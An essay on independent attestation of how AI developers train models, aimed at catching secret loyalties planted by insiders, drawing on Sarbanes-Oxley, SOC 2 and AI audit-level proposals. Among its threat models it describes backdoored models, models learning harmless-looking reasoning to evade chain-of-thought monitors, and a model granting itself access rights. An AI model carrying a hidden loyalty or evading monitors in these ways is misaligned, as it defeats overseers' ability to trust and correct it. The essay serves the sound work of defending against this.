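| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Logs that reveal tampering, with checks on the hardware itself | Entirely new methods of evasion and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

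At AAL-1, the auditor mostly tests a single system. The auditor can query several versions of it, switch off its safety filters and interview key staff, but largely accepts the developer's statements without checking them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this would not count as an audit in some other fields.

At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. Gathering it includes repeating a sample of the developer's own tests, comparing the audited model with the one customers use, and asking staff in different departments how they make decisions in practice. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the developer is not actively deceiving anyone.

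AAL-3 removes most limits on what the auditor may examine. The auditor can read the weights of every model, interview anyone relevant and review major training decisions as the company makes them. This is close to an embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators have employee-like access. Compute accounting, which tracks how the developer used its computing power, should expose large undeclared training runs. At AAL-4, several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections and test hardware for tampering. Brundage and colleagues envision it for uses as demanding as verifying a US-China agreement.

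Partial checks of the training history therefore become possible at AAL-2. An auditor could sample changes to the fine-tuning data and confirm that two people approved each one. This might well expose a careless developer, but it would not expose a model swap if the run that produced the poisoned version was missing from the records.

AAL-3 is the first level at which an auditor could check the history as a whole, but a small run might still go undetected. The paper's example of an AAL-3 finding is that there were no undisclosed runs above an agreed threshold. Planting a loyalty by fine-tuning can take far less computing power than pretraining, so such a run could fall below that threshold. According to the paper, only AAL-4 would detect relatively small hidden runs. AAL-4 is also the level designed for a developer whose leaders might corrupt the monitoring.

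Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest this group might include any company that in the past year had produced a system within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by early to mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments were made soon, though they were uncertain about both.

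Audits at the levels recommended now would therefore be unlikely to catch an executive who was hiding a loyalty. They could still catch missing approvals and poor access controls, which an intruder or a junior employee might exploit. They would also give both sides practice before anyone attempts a harder audit.

Developers would also have reasons beyond goodwill to accept the audits. Governments could require them when buying AI, and insurers could add commercial pressure. If a developer refused access without good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors sometimes do. But Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave open which developers should have to meet the higher levels.

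### Who receives the result

Forethought wants developers to share information about their models and safeguards with government officials, legislators from all major parties, expert bodies, and a significant number of their own employees. The public would see a redacted version where full publication was too dangerous. Independent auditors would confirm that the information was accurate and that the developer had not used the redactions to hide anything else.

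Banerjee and Aarne want the results of red-team exercises classified so that they do not help attackers. The participating companies would share anonymised lessons, but customers would learn nothing about a particular model. The exercises could improve security across the industry, but unlike an attestation, they would not give users an opinion to rely on.

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Everyone else may get a summary or a redacted version. At AAL-3, an oversight body would also receive the unredacted report and could inspect the audit itself. This matters if the chief executive is the suspect, because at lower levels the full findings might go to the suspect and the board but to nobody outside the company.

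Sending the findings to the government solves that problem but can create another. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that the only agencies positioned to monitor models for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch, which also has enormous leverage over developers. If a president wanted models to be secretly loyal to him or her, the people responsible for detecting this would work for the president. Forethought's inclusion of legislators from every major party partly addresses this, provided the legislators have someone independent who can tell them whether the information is true.

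## Sarbanes-Oxley and SOC 2 as a template

Sarbanes-Oxley and SOC 2 are the nearest existing templates for an attestation of how AI models are trained. Investors in public companies, like the legislators Forethought wants to inform, rely on information they cannot check themselves. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the U.S. Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, which divides responsibility for a company's financial controls among its executives, its auditor and a body that oversees auditors. A SOC 2 report is a voluntary counterpart for customers of software companies, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a supplier's security and related controls.

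### Who answers for what under Sarbanes-Oxley

Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify personally, in every quarterly and annual report, that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's controls. They must also certify that they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about any fraud, however small, that involves management or anyone else with a significant role in the controls. Section 906 sets a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false report.

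Section 404 adds a yearly assessment of a company's controls over financial reporting. Under *15 USC 7262*, as published by OpenJurist, management must accept responsibility for adequate controls and assess how effective they were at the end of the financial year. The firm that audits the accounts must then attest to that assessment. Emerging growth companies and smaller filers are exempt from the attestation requirement, according to a summary of current law on the legal-text site PolicyRisk.

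PCAOB's *AS 2201* governs the auditor's part. The auditor identifies what could go wrong in the accounts, then the controls that should stop it, and tests only the controls that matter for the conclusion. The auditor must vary the tests from year to year so that staff can't predict them. If management restricts what the auditor may examine, or refuses to confirm key facts in writing, the auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion.

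The PCAOB also inspects auditors, every year for firms with more than 100 public-company clients and at least once every three years for the rest. It must publish a report on each inspection. According to *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, this is unique among American regulators with inspection powers. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. An industry executive told MeriTalk that the voluntary White House Accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, has similar layers of oversight.

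### SOC 2 reports

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of reports that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) designed. In a SOC 2 report, the supplier's management describes a system's services, software, data, staff, procedures and boundaries. Management then asserts in writing that the description is accurate and that the controls meet the chosen criteria, and an accountant attests to that assertion.

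The criteria come from the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory.

Processing integrity is the SOC 2 category closest to the integrity of a training process. It means that processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, so that it meets the company's objectives. The detailed criteria cover data input, processing, output and storage. For an AI developer, the inputs would be datasets and reward code, the processing would be the training run, and the outputs would be checkpoints. But the company sets its own objectives, so a run that correctly carries out a bad instruction can satisfy the criteria.

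The compulsory security criteria also require a company to authorise, test and approve changes to its data and software. Even a report limited to security could therefore include an approval rule for training, if management has included the training systems in the report's scope.

A Type 1 report covers the description and the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and their results. Under AS 2201, a report on an outside supplier's controls that includes no tests of operation provides no evidence that the controls worked effectively. A Type 1 report could establish that a developer had a sensible approval rule on 1 March, but it would not show whether anyone followed the rule in April.

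Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the AICPA has recently joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in offering a certification of the business risk from AI systems and agents. Business risk is much broader than tampering with training, and a customer would have to read the detailed criteria to learn whether the certification addresses tampering.

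### One approval rule over one year

Suppose a developer's declared process includes a control requiring a second, independent employee to approve the dataset and reward code before each post-training run starts. The company and numbers in this example are invented, but the steps follow AS 2201.

The risk is that one researcher could teach the model to favour somebody by adding examples to the data or a condition to the scoring code. The control is meant to ensure that no single person can decide what the model learns in a post-training run.

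**Design.** The auditor asks whether the rule would achieve its objective if competent people always followed it. The usual method is a walkthrough, in which the auditor picks one run and follows it from the researcher's proposal to the saved checkpoint, using the same documents and software as the staff and questioning them at each important step.

The walkthrough shows that the second employee approves a folder by name, so a researcher could change the files in it after the approval without anyone breaking the rule. The developer fixes this deficiency in design by recording the hash of every approved file and blocking any run whose files don't match.

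In assessing the design, the auditor would also ask whether a restart after a crash counts as a new run, whether the approver reports to the person who wants the approval, and whether anyone could review 40,000 training examples in the two hours that approvers usually take.

**Operation.** The developer starts 400 post-training runs during the year. The auditor takes the list of runs from the computing cluster's scheduler, because a list from the approval system would leave out any run that nobody approved. The auditor samples 40 runs (the right sample size is calculated statistically) and checks that each had an independent approver, an approval dated before the launch, and matching hashes.

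AS 2201 ranks the available tests by how much evidence they ordinarily give. From least to most, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough alone. Here the auditor could recompute the hashes and try to launch an unapproved run on a test system. In later years, the auditor might not need to repeat the launch test if the blocking software had not changed and the developer still properly controlled who could change it.

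Thirty-nine of the forty runs pass, and one is an exception. That run crashed on a Saturday night, and the engineer on call corrected a line of reward code and restarted the run with an emergency setting that skips the check. Nobody approved the new code until Monday morning.

A control can count as effective without working every time, so the auditor needs to know whether this was an isolated slip. A search of the scheduler's records shows that engineers used the emergency setting for 12 of the 400 runs. In five of those runs, nobody ever reviewed the changed code.

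AS 2201 sorts problems with controls into three grades. A deficiency exists when a control's design or operation does not let staff prevent or detect errors in time. A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility of the company failing to prevent or detect a material error in its accounts. A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but important enough that the people who oversee financial reporting should know about it.

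The grade depends on what could have gone wrong, so it makes no difference that the engineer was honestly fixing a bug. Other controls can reduce the severity only if they are precise enough to catch a material error. The table applies these rules to the emergency setting, with "a harmful change to a released model" in place of an error in the accounts.

| What happens after an emergency launch | Likely grade | Consequence |
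|---|---|---|
| An independent employee must review the code before anyone can release the model | Deficiency | The auditor tells management in writing |
| Staff have always reviewed the code before a release, but no rule requires it | Significant deficiency | The auditor also writes to the audit committee |
| Staff can release the model without any review | Material weakness | The auditor gives an adverse opinion |

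These grades are judgements, and another auditor might grade the middle case higher or lower. The five unreviewed runs belong in the bottom row if their models could have reached customers.

**Opinion.** A clean opinion under AS 2201 states that the company "maintained, in all material respects, effective internal control over financial reporting" as of a specified date. If there is even one material weakness, the auditor must issue an adverse opinion and identify the weakness in the report. An adverse opinion on the developer might read: "Because of the material weakness described below, the company did not maintain effective control over the approval of post-training runs as of 31 December."

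In a SOC 2 report, the accountant lists the exception among the test results and decides whether it is serious enough to qualify the opinion, instead of assigning it one of these grades. A qualified opinion might read, "Except for the emergency launches described below, the approval control operated effectively throughout the period from 1 January to 31 December."

Suppose the developer removes the emergency setting in October and the new arrangement runs long enough for the auditor to test it. Under AS 2201, the auditor can then give a clean opinion as of 31 December without testing the old arrangement. This makes sense for financial reporting because the auditor separately checks the year's accounts. But a model trained in March under the faulty control may still be on sale. A Type 2 report fits better because it covers the whole period, and an opinion tied to a particular model, covering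 every month of its training, would be better still.

A company with an adverse opinion can also ask its auditor for a separate report on whether the weakness still exists, though PCAOB's *AS 6115* does not require this. In this example, such a report could reassure customers about future models but not about those already trained.

### What section 404 costs and what it buys

Companies have complained about section 404 from the start. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* records the criticism that the section is too burdensome for small and medium-sized companies. Cunningham (2025) told a House subcommittee that a reassessment of the auditor's attestation was overdue.

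The early rules created a natural experiment by letting companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands delay complying. Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) compared companies just above and just below that threshold. Compliance roughly doubled audit fees. It made reported earnings more conservative, as Congress had intended, but on balance it reduced the market value of small companies.

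Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay reached a result more favourable to attestation in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (2017). They estimated that small companies exempt from the auditor's attestation between 2007 and 2014 saved $388 million in audit fees, but lost $719 million in operating performance because of weak controls they failed to report and repair. The savings are easier to measure than the losses, which depend on an estimate of how many companies had unreported weaknesses.

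The cost objection is weak for a frontier developer. Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would be less than 0.01% of that. Delays to training could cost much more than the auditor's fee, and neither study of section 404 helps to estimate that cost.

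### How often auditors fall short

The PCAOB's inspections test whether auditors do the work behind their opinions. Part I.A of an inspection report contains the most serious findings, in which the firm signed an opinion on the accounts or the controls without enough evidence to support it. The accounts may still have been correct. The table shows how often inspectors found such failures in audits by the Big Four firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC). The figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025), and the last comes from Ho and Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026).

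| Inspection year | Big Four audits with a Part I.A finding |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Smaller firms do worse than the Big 4. Across all the firms inspected in 2024, the deficiency rate was 39%. In 2025, the two next-largest firms had rates in the 30s, according to Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won't Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms*. The PCAOB inspects auditors of brokerage firms under a separate programme, and its inspectors found fault with 66% of the audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

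Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so these rates do not apply to audits in general. The Center for Audit Quality, in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), also cautions that the findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm. The Center represents the audit profession and has an interest in this reading, but its point about what inspections measure is fair. Even so, auditors with decades of practice, detailed standards and the threat of inspection have often signed opinions they could not properly support, and the first auditors of AI training would have much less to guide them.

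The sudden improvement in 2025 may reflect weaker inspections rather than better audits. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post puts the odds of such a fall in deficiency rates happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. Ernst & Young's rate dropped from 37% to 28% and then to 5% in successive inspections. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, had replaced all but one member of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. The PCAOB published a report on the previous year's improvement but offered no such explanation for the 2025 one.

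The author suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings after the firms objected, but admits that this is speculation. The calculation makes luck unlikely, but the cause could be better audits, gentler inspections or a change in which audits the inspectors chose. Enforcement also slowed. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 actions over audits in 2025 before the PCAOB's chair left in July, and five under her acting successor. Outsiders cannot tell whether the audits improved, because the law keeps the exchanges between inspectors and firms confidential. An "auditor of auditors" for AI would have the same weakness if its working papers were secret and the government could replace its board.

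### SOC 2 reports that looked alike

SOC 2 has no equivalent of the PCAOB's public inspections. Instead, accountants review each other's work under an AICPA programme. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes new guidance for those reviewers as the number of reports grows. In *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, practitioners warned that a few examiners could sign off on many reports for clients of the same compliance-software company. One said that some providers' reports were identical except for the client's logo.

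In March 2026, the anonymous group DeepDelver made much more serious allegations about Delve, a startup that sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleged that the company faked evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions, which audit firms simply signed. Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning* relays the claim that 493 of 494 leaked reports were essentially the same document and that all 259 Type 2 reports recorded no security incidents.

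Delve has disputed aspects of the claims, and *The Delve Scandal*, a law-firm commentary on Mondaq, treats them as unresolved. The lack of incidents is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a SOC 2 report has to describe only fairly serious incidents, and many young companies may go months without one. The identical text would be harder to explain if the leaked documents are genuine. Opinions normally use standard wording, but different companies should have different systems and test results.

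If the allegations are true, the Type 2 format offered no protection, because the evidence and the conclusions came from the same source. An auditor of training would face a similar risk if the developer's software both produced the approval records and summarised them for the auditor. Taking the list of training runs from the cluster's scheduler helps only if the people who operate the approval system cannot edit the scheduler's records.

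### Dollars and training runs

Financial auditors can measure the size of a problem in money. They judge a weak control partly by how much money passes through it, and an account generally can't be overstated by more than its recorded balance. A faulty control over petty cash is therefore unlikely to matter to a large company's accounts.

In Kwon and colleagues' account, 32 examples corrupted a safety classifier, so the size of a change to the training data is a poor guide to its effect. An auditor might tolerate three unapproved invoices out of 400, but three unapproved training runs might include the only one that mattered. An attestation would need its own definition of "material", and the safest definition would count any unreviewed change to what a released model learned from as material. Developers restart and merge runs so often that a rule this strict could produce many adverse opinions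 at first.

Financial auditors also test the accounts directly, for instance by asking a bank to confirm a balance, and AS 2201 requires such tests however good the controls appear. The equivalent for training is to test the finished model, which often fails to reveal a loyalty. People would therefore have to rely more on an opinion on training controls than they do on an opinion on financial controls, with less other evidence to support it. A clean test of the model also could not replace a test of the approval rule. AS 2201 likewise does not allow an auditor to infer that a financial control works from the absence of errors in the accounts.

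Another problem with SOC 2 is that the client chooses the scope. Management defines the system's boundary and decides which criteria to include besides security. A developer could leave out the training cluster, and a hurried customer could still take a clean report as assurance about the model. The Mondaq commentary advises customers to ask which systems a report covers and which it excludes. A large buyer could refuse any report that omits training.

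### When management overrides the control

The control in the example stops a researcher who acts alone. It may not stop the chief executive, who can ask one trusted researcher to prepare the data and another to approve it. The hashes would match, the dates would be in order, and the auditor would find nothing wrong in the 40 tests.

AS 2201 notes that collusion or improper management override can defeat internal controls. It directs the auditor to look for controls that address this risk, such as checks on unusual transactions and late changes to the accounts, and to assess whether the board's audit committee effectively supervises management. Evidence of fraud by senior management, whatever the amount, is an indicator of a material weakness. An auditor of AI training could look closely at runs that executives requested, last-minute changes before a release, and approvals by people who rarely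 give them. These checks might expose a clumsy override, but a patient executive could avoid detection by making the run look routine.

Supporters of audits can reply that the control still raises the number of people who must collude. Without it, the executive needs one researcher, or nobody if able to start a run alone. The control adds an approver, and perhaps an administrator to hide the run and a manager to lie to the auditor. Suppose each of these four people has a 30% chance of refusing or reporting the plan, independently of the others. One accomplice would cooperate 70% of the time, but all four would do so only about 24% of the time.

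An executive looking for accomplices would choose people likely to agree, so requiring a second employee's approval is a much stronger safeguard if somebody else chooses the approver. The developer could assign approvers by lot, or have them report to the audit committee, which could protect them from dismissal. These changes would add little burden. Without them, "a second, independent employee" may have the same boss as the first.

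The reply also depends on the accomplices being people. In Forethought's main scenario, AI systems do most of the research, and a developer might let them review each other's work. Two copies of one model could share the same secret loyalty, in which case a second approval would add almost no protection. At least one approver would have to be a person, or an AI system that came from a different source and that the executive could not alter.

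### Would a stock-market listing bring in section 404?

Several frontier developers already belong to listed companies, including Google and Meta. SpaceX, which owns xAI according to Axios's *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), went public in 2026. Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October and amended it on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). OpenAI filed confidentially in June, but according to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI's chief executive has signalled that the company won't go ahead with its listing.

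A publicly listed developer is subject to section 404, but the section covers almost none of its training. PCAOB's *A Layperson's Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)* distinguishes controls over operations, legal compliance, and financial reporting, and explains that section 404 concerns only the last. A rule about who approves a training dataset is mainly a control over operations. A listed developer could let every researcher start training runs without review and still receive a clean section 404 opinion.

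Financial audits overlap slightly with oversight of training. An auditor will want to confirm that the developer recorded its computing costs correctly. The definition of financial controls in AS 2201 also covers unauthorised use of company assets that could materially affect the accounts. An enormous secret training run might qualify, but a small fine-tuning run that planted a loyalty would cost far too little to be material. The damage would appear in the accounts only later, if customers discovered the loyalty and left or sued.

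Going public forces a developer to write about its risks. CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that almost a third of the company's 335-page filing concerns risks. They include insiders with access to its systems, and models that pass flaws to their successors in ways that would be hard to detect. The auditor's opinion on controls does not cover these pages, because AS 2201 limits it to the financial statements and related disclosures.

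Section 302 covers more, since officers certify each entire quarterly and annual report, and SEC rules require them to evaluate the controls over everything the report must disclose. If an annual report falsely claimed that two people approved every training run, the executives who certified it could be personally liable. But section 302 does not require a developer to make that claim, and no auditor would have to check it.

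A newly listed company normally has until its second annual report to comply with section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley. Emerging growth companies are exempt from the auditor's attestation, but Anthropic would not qualify because its 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion and the limit is a little over $1.2 billion a year.

The audit committee may be the most useful thing that a listing brings. Sarbanes-Oxley requires its members to be independent of management and gives them, rather than the chief executive, the power to hire and supervise the financial auditor. Independence matters at a company such as Anthropic, where outside shareholders could not outvote founders who overrode a control. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that a vehicle controlled by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. However, a trust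 whose five trustees have no financial stake will be able to elect a majority of the directors. A committee of such directors could commission an attestation of training and receive the findings directly, although section 404 would not require it to.

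## What a developer must declare before anyone can attest to it

An audit committee that commissioned an attestation of training would first need its own company to declare in writing how it trained the model. The declaration would have to be precise enough that an outsider could find it false.

### Claims an auditor can accept

Under the PCAOB standard, criteria must be objective, measurable, complete and relevant. The IAASB's similar list requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The PCAOB's text comes from older AICPA standards. In May 2017, new AICPA standards based on the international one took effect in place of those, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

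The claim "We train our models responsibly" is too vague to measure, and nobody could tell what it leaves out. It also isn't relevant in ICAEW's sense, because it would not help readers of the opinion decide anything.

An auditor can attest to the statement "Every dataset in this run is on the attached list" as a claim about data. Two auditors with the same file-access logs would find the same file missing from the list, and a bank worried about poisoned data could use the finding. But the list would be incomplete for an opinion on how the developer trained the model, because it leaves out the reward code.

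Under the IAASB standard, an auditor who can't get unsuitable criteria changed must decline the work as an assurance engagement, unless the law requires it. An auditor who discovers the problem after accepting the work must consider withdrawing, and one who stays must give a qualified or adverse conclusion or decline to give one. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors also can't avoid the problem by doing a lighter review based on the same vague criteria.

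Users of the auditor's report must also be able to see the criteria. If only certain parties can see them, the PCAOB standard restricts the report to those parties. A developer that kept its whole declared process secret therefore could not offer the public an auditor's opinion on it. It could probably publish the rules ("every dataset is on a list, with its source and hash") and show the list only to the auditor.

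Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set criteria themselves, instead of merely confirming whatever the company chose to measure. Under the PCAOB standard, the client or the responsible party selects the criteria, so an auditor with better ones would have to persuade the developer to use them or refuse the job. Criteria that groups of experts develop and put out for public comment ordinarily count as suitable under the standard, which gives developers a good reason to agree on one format instead of each writing its own.

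### What the declaration has to cover

The natural scope of the declaration is the model's ancestry, meaning everything that could have affected what the model learned, including earlier models. It excludes the many experiments that had no effect on the model, although the auditor still needs a bare list of them to confirm that they had none.

**Intended behaviour.** A secret loyalty is secret relative to what the developer told people the model would do, so the declaration has to identify the document that describes this intended behaviour, and its version. Some developers already publish such a document. Anthropic's is "Claude's constitution", and *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, includes actions contrary to that constitution among the actions of concern. Such documents make poor audit criteria, because competent readers will often disagree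 about whether an answer complies, but they are still useful as a reference. If the developer lists the data it used to teach each part of the document, an auditor can look for training data that correspond to no part of it.

**Data.** The developer must declare each dataset's source, date and hash. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording stable addresses and timestamps for web pages, and logging every filter and transformation for all data. Each filter also needs a version and a hash, because an attacker could replace it with a worse one. Data from outside suppliers is harder to attest to, because a hash identifies a file but can't establish that the supplier's staff were honest. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to treat this data with extra suspicion, and think more research is needed on how suppliers can prove its integrity.

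**Synthetic data.** The declaration should identify the model that wrote each dataset, because a model trained on that data can learn more from it than the developer intended. Early in the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic used transcripts from earlier models. Those models had been trained in a similar way on the output of still earlier ones, and the first models in the chain had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their written reasoning. Anthropic discloses this in a footnote as the main indirect pressure of that kind that it knows of. A declaration covering only Mythos Preview's own training run would have omitted that incentive. Describing every earlier model again in each declaration would be impractical, but a developer could cite the earlier model's own declaration, if one exists.

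The developer must declare the code and settings used for training, including the exact code version, the hyperparameters (settings that people choose, such as how far each step moves the weights) and the random seeds. Even with all of these, a second run may not produce identical weights. Banerjee and Aarne point out that auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play.

**Reward models, graders and environments.** An environment is a reinforcement learning task and the code that scores it. The score may come from a reward model, which a developer trains to predict how good an answer is, or from a grader, a language model that reads a transcript and marks it. The developer should declare the version of each and exactly what information it receives. A complete list can still include flawed items. Anthropic checked its environments before training Mythos Preview and fixed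 numerous problems, but it knows it still trained on some bad ones.

**Lineage.** Every checkpoint needs a recorded parent, or several parents if the developer merged models. Restarts belong here too.

**People and approvals.** The declaration sets out who may change each of these things and who must approve the change. It must now also cover AI systems, since Anthropic's staff use Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data. If a model wrote or reviewed a change, the record should identify the model and the employee responsible for the change.

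**Exceptions.** Every departure from the rules goes here, with its cause and its size.

**Models for internal use.** A model that customers never see can still write code and data for its successors, and it can surprise its developer. Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview before anyone outside did, and later admitted that it had not known how risky the model was when it made that decision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model in limited internal use failed in ways the company's tests had missed, and that OpenAI paused access. OpenAI's governance framework covers internally deployed models only in some cases. An attestation limited to released models would miss a disloyal internal model used only to prepare training data.

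### A sample declaration

The declaration below describes an invented post-training run. "Now" means an auditor with good access could check the line from ordinary records or with a quick test. "At high cost" means the check would require repeating training or reconstructing a great deal of activity. "No" means no known method would settle the question. A model's chain of thought is the text in which it reasons before it answers.

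| Line | Checkable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run 417 began from checkpoint C-88 on 3 March and ended with checkpoint C-91 on 11 March. Annex A gives their hashes. | Now | The auditor can hash the stored files again. |
| 2. The run loaded the 14 datasets in Annex B and no others. The annex gives each one's source, date and hash. | Now | The storage system logs which files a run opens. |
| 3. Checkpoint C-72 wrote all the synthetic examples in datasets 9 to 11. | At high cost | The text doesn't reveal its author, so the auditor has to trace examples back to the jobs that produced them. |
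| 4. The run used version e71d of the training code and the settings in Annex C. | Now | The launch record contains both. |
| 5. Annex D lists all 38 environments and six graders, with every field that each scorer receives. No scorer receives the chain of thought. | Now | The auditor can compare logged inputs with the annex. |
| 6. The declared code, data and settings turn C-88 into C-91, apart from small numerical differences. | At high cost | Somebody has to repeat some or all of the run. |
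| 7. Researcher A proposed the run. Researcher B, who has a different manager, approved it before it began. | Now | The approval system and staff records contain this. |
| 8. Nobody put pressure on B to approve it. | No | A private conversation may leave no record. |
| 9. There was one exception. On 6 March, an engineer corrected the scoring code for environment 22 after a crash, and 3,100 episodes used the new code before B reviewed it. | Now | The code history and the cluster's scheduler have the times. |
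| 10. There were no other exceptions. | At high cost | The auditor has to account for every relevant job and code change over nine days. |
| 11. Staff began using C-90 internally on 9 March. | Now | Access logs record each use. |
| 12. The company meant the run to improve spreadsheet work, within version 5 of its published behaviour rules. Nobody meant it to favour any person or group. | No | Tests can cast doubt on an intention but can't confirm it. |

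Most of the easy checks compare one record with another, so they provide little assurance if the same person can edit both. Exceptions are also difficult to audit, as lines 9 and 10 show. An auditor can easily confirm the exception that the developer admits, but a dishonest developer might well admit a small one to look candid, and establishing that there were no others takes far more work.

Nobody can check lines 8 and 12, the two that bear most directly on a disloyal executive. Under the IAASB standard, the auditor must expect to find evidence for the conclusion, so these lines should stay outside the attested part. Named executives could sign them as a separate statement, as executives do under section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley. The auditor must in any case ask the appropriate people whether they know of any intentional misstatement. A liar would still sign the statement, but everyone else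 involved would have to either lie in writing or speak up.

### Keeping up with daily changes

The Olmo 3 team repeated its post-training stages with different settings and kept whatever worked. A declaration that fixed every setting in advance would be false within days at any developer that works this way. What the developer can fix in advance is the set of rules for making changes. For example:

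- Anyone on the team may restart a crashed run from its last checkpoint with unchanged code.
- A researcher may adjust the learning rate within a stated range, and the software logs it.
- A new dataset or environment needs a second person's approval before a run loads it.
- Changing what a grader can see, or training on a test that the developer has reserved for checking models, requires approval from outside the training team and a new version of the declaration.

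According to Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, after employees had tried an early version, the company added environments that penalised the model for, among other things, giving itself access rights it should not have. Under the rules above, this would be a routine change with two names on it. Anthropic also says it keeps its main monitoring and auditing methods out of training so that they remain a fair test of the model. Training directly on one of them would be a breach, whatever the reason.

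A log of changes is worth more if nobody can rewrite it later. A standard way to achieve this is to chain the entries together with hashes:

*h*ₜ = *H*(*h*ₜ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₜ ‖ *e*ₜ)

Here *e*ₜ is the new entry, with the time, the files before and after, the reason and the approver. *r*ₜ is a random number, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the hash from the previous entry, *H* is the hash function, and the bars mean that the pieces are joined end to end. Altering any old entry changes every hash after it. At the end of each day, the developer sends the latest hash to the auditor, who learns nothing about the research from it. Without the random number, an outsider could guess a short entry such as "learning rate halved" and test the guess against the hash. Months later, the developer shows the auditor the entries, and the auditor recomputes the chain, which reveals any alteration made after the hash was sent.

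The developer should send the hash of the log before anyone tests the new checkpoint. Otherwise, if a test finds that the model oddly favors one cloud-computing company, somebody could delete the log entry for the dataset responsible or add an approval that nobody gave. If the hash has already been sent, they would have had to falsify the log before there was any bad result to explain.

A person who plants a loyalty in a model knows about it beforehand, and can write a false entry at the time or leave one out. The hash only establishes that the text existed on a certain day and has not changed since. It does not establish that the training run matches the text, though cryptography and special hardware may help with that. A developer could also prepare two chains and later produce the more flattering one, so it must send every hash to the same recipient, in sequence. Despite these limits,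 the person who plants the loyalty now has to invent a story on the day and keep it consistent with everything other people log afterwards.

The main objection to these requirements is the burden on researchers. Software can record the files, times and hashes, so researchers would mostly have to write the reasons, and many of those will be useless, such as "fix bug". A developer could also avoid the burden by adopting very permissive rules, but anyone who read the declaration would see that.

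An auditor's opinion also has to stay current. Brundage and colleagues want findings to carry explicit assumptions and to lapse automatically when those no longer hold. An opinion on the run above, for example, might lapse on the day the developer adopts new rules on graders.

Developers can also record corrections to documents they have published. Anthropic added a changelog to its report on Mythos Preview three days after the date of the report. One correction clarified that the company had stress-tested one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. Readers who had relied on the stronger claim could see that it had changed.

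### When graders read the model's reasoning

Developers monitor a model's chain of thought for signs of cheating or bad intentions. If training rewards the model partly for how its reasoning looks, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while behaving as before. A developer that wants to rely on this monitoring therefore has to hide the chain of thought from whatever assigns the rewards.

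Anthropic said in April 2026 that it did not train against chains of thought, with two exceptions. First, it had filtered some fine-tuning data, based on transcripts from earlier models, with tools that had access to the reasoning. Second, an error gave the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos Preview. The affected environments involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the way the models reason.

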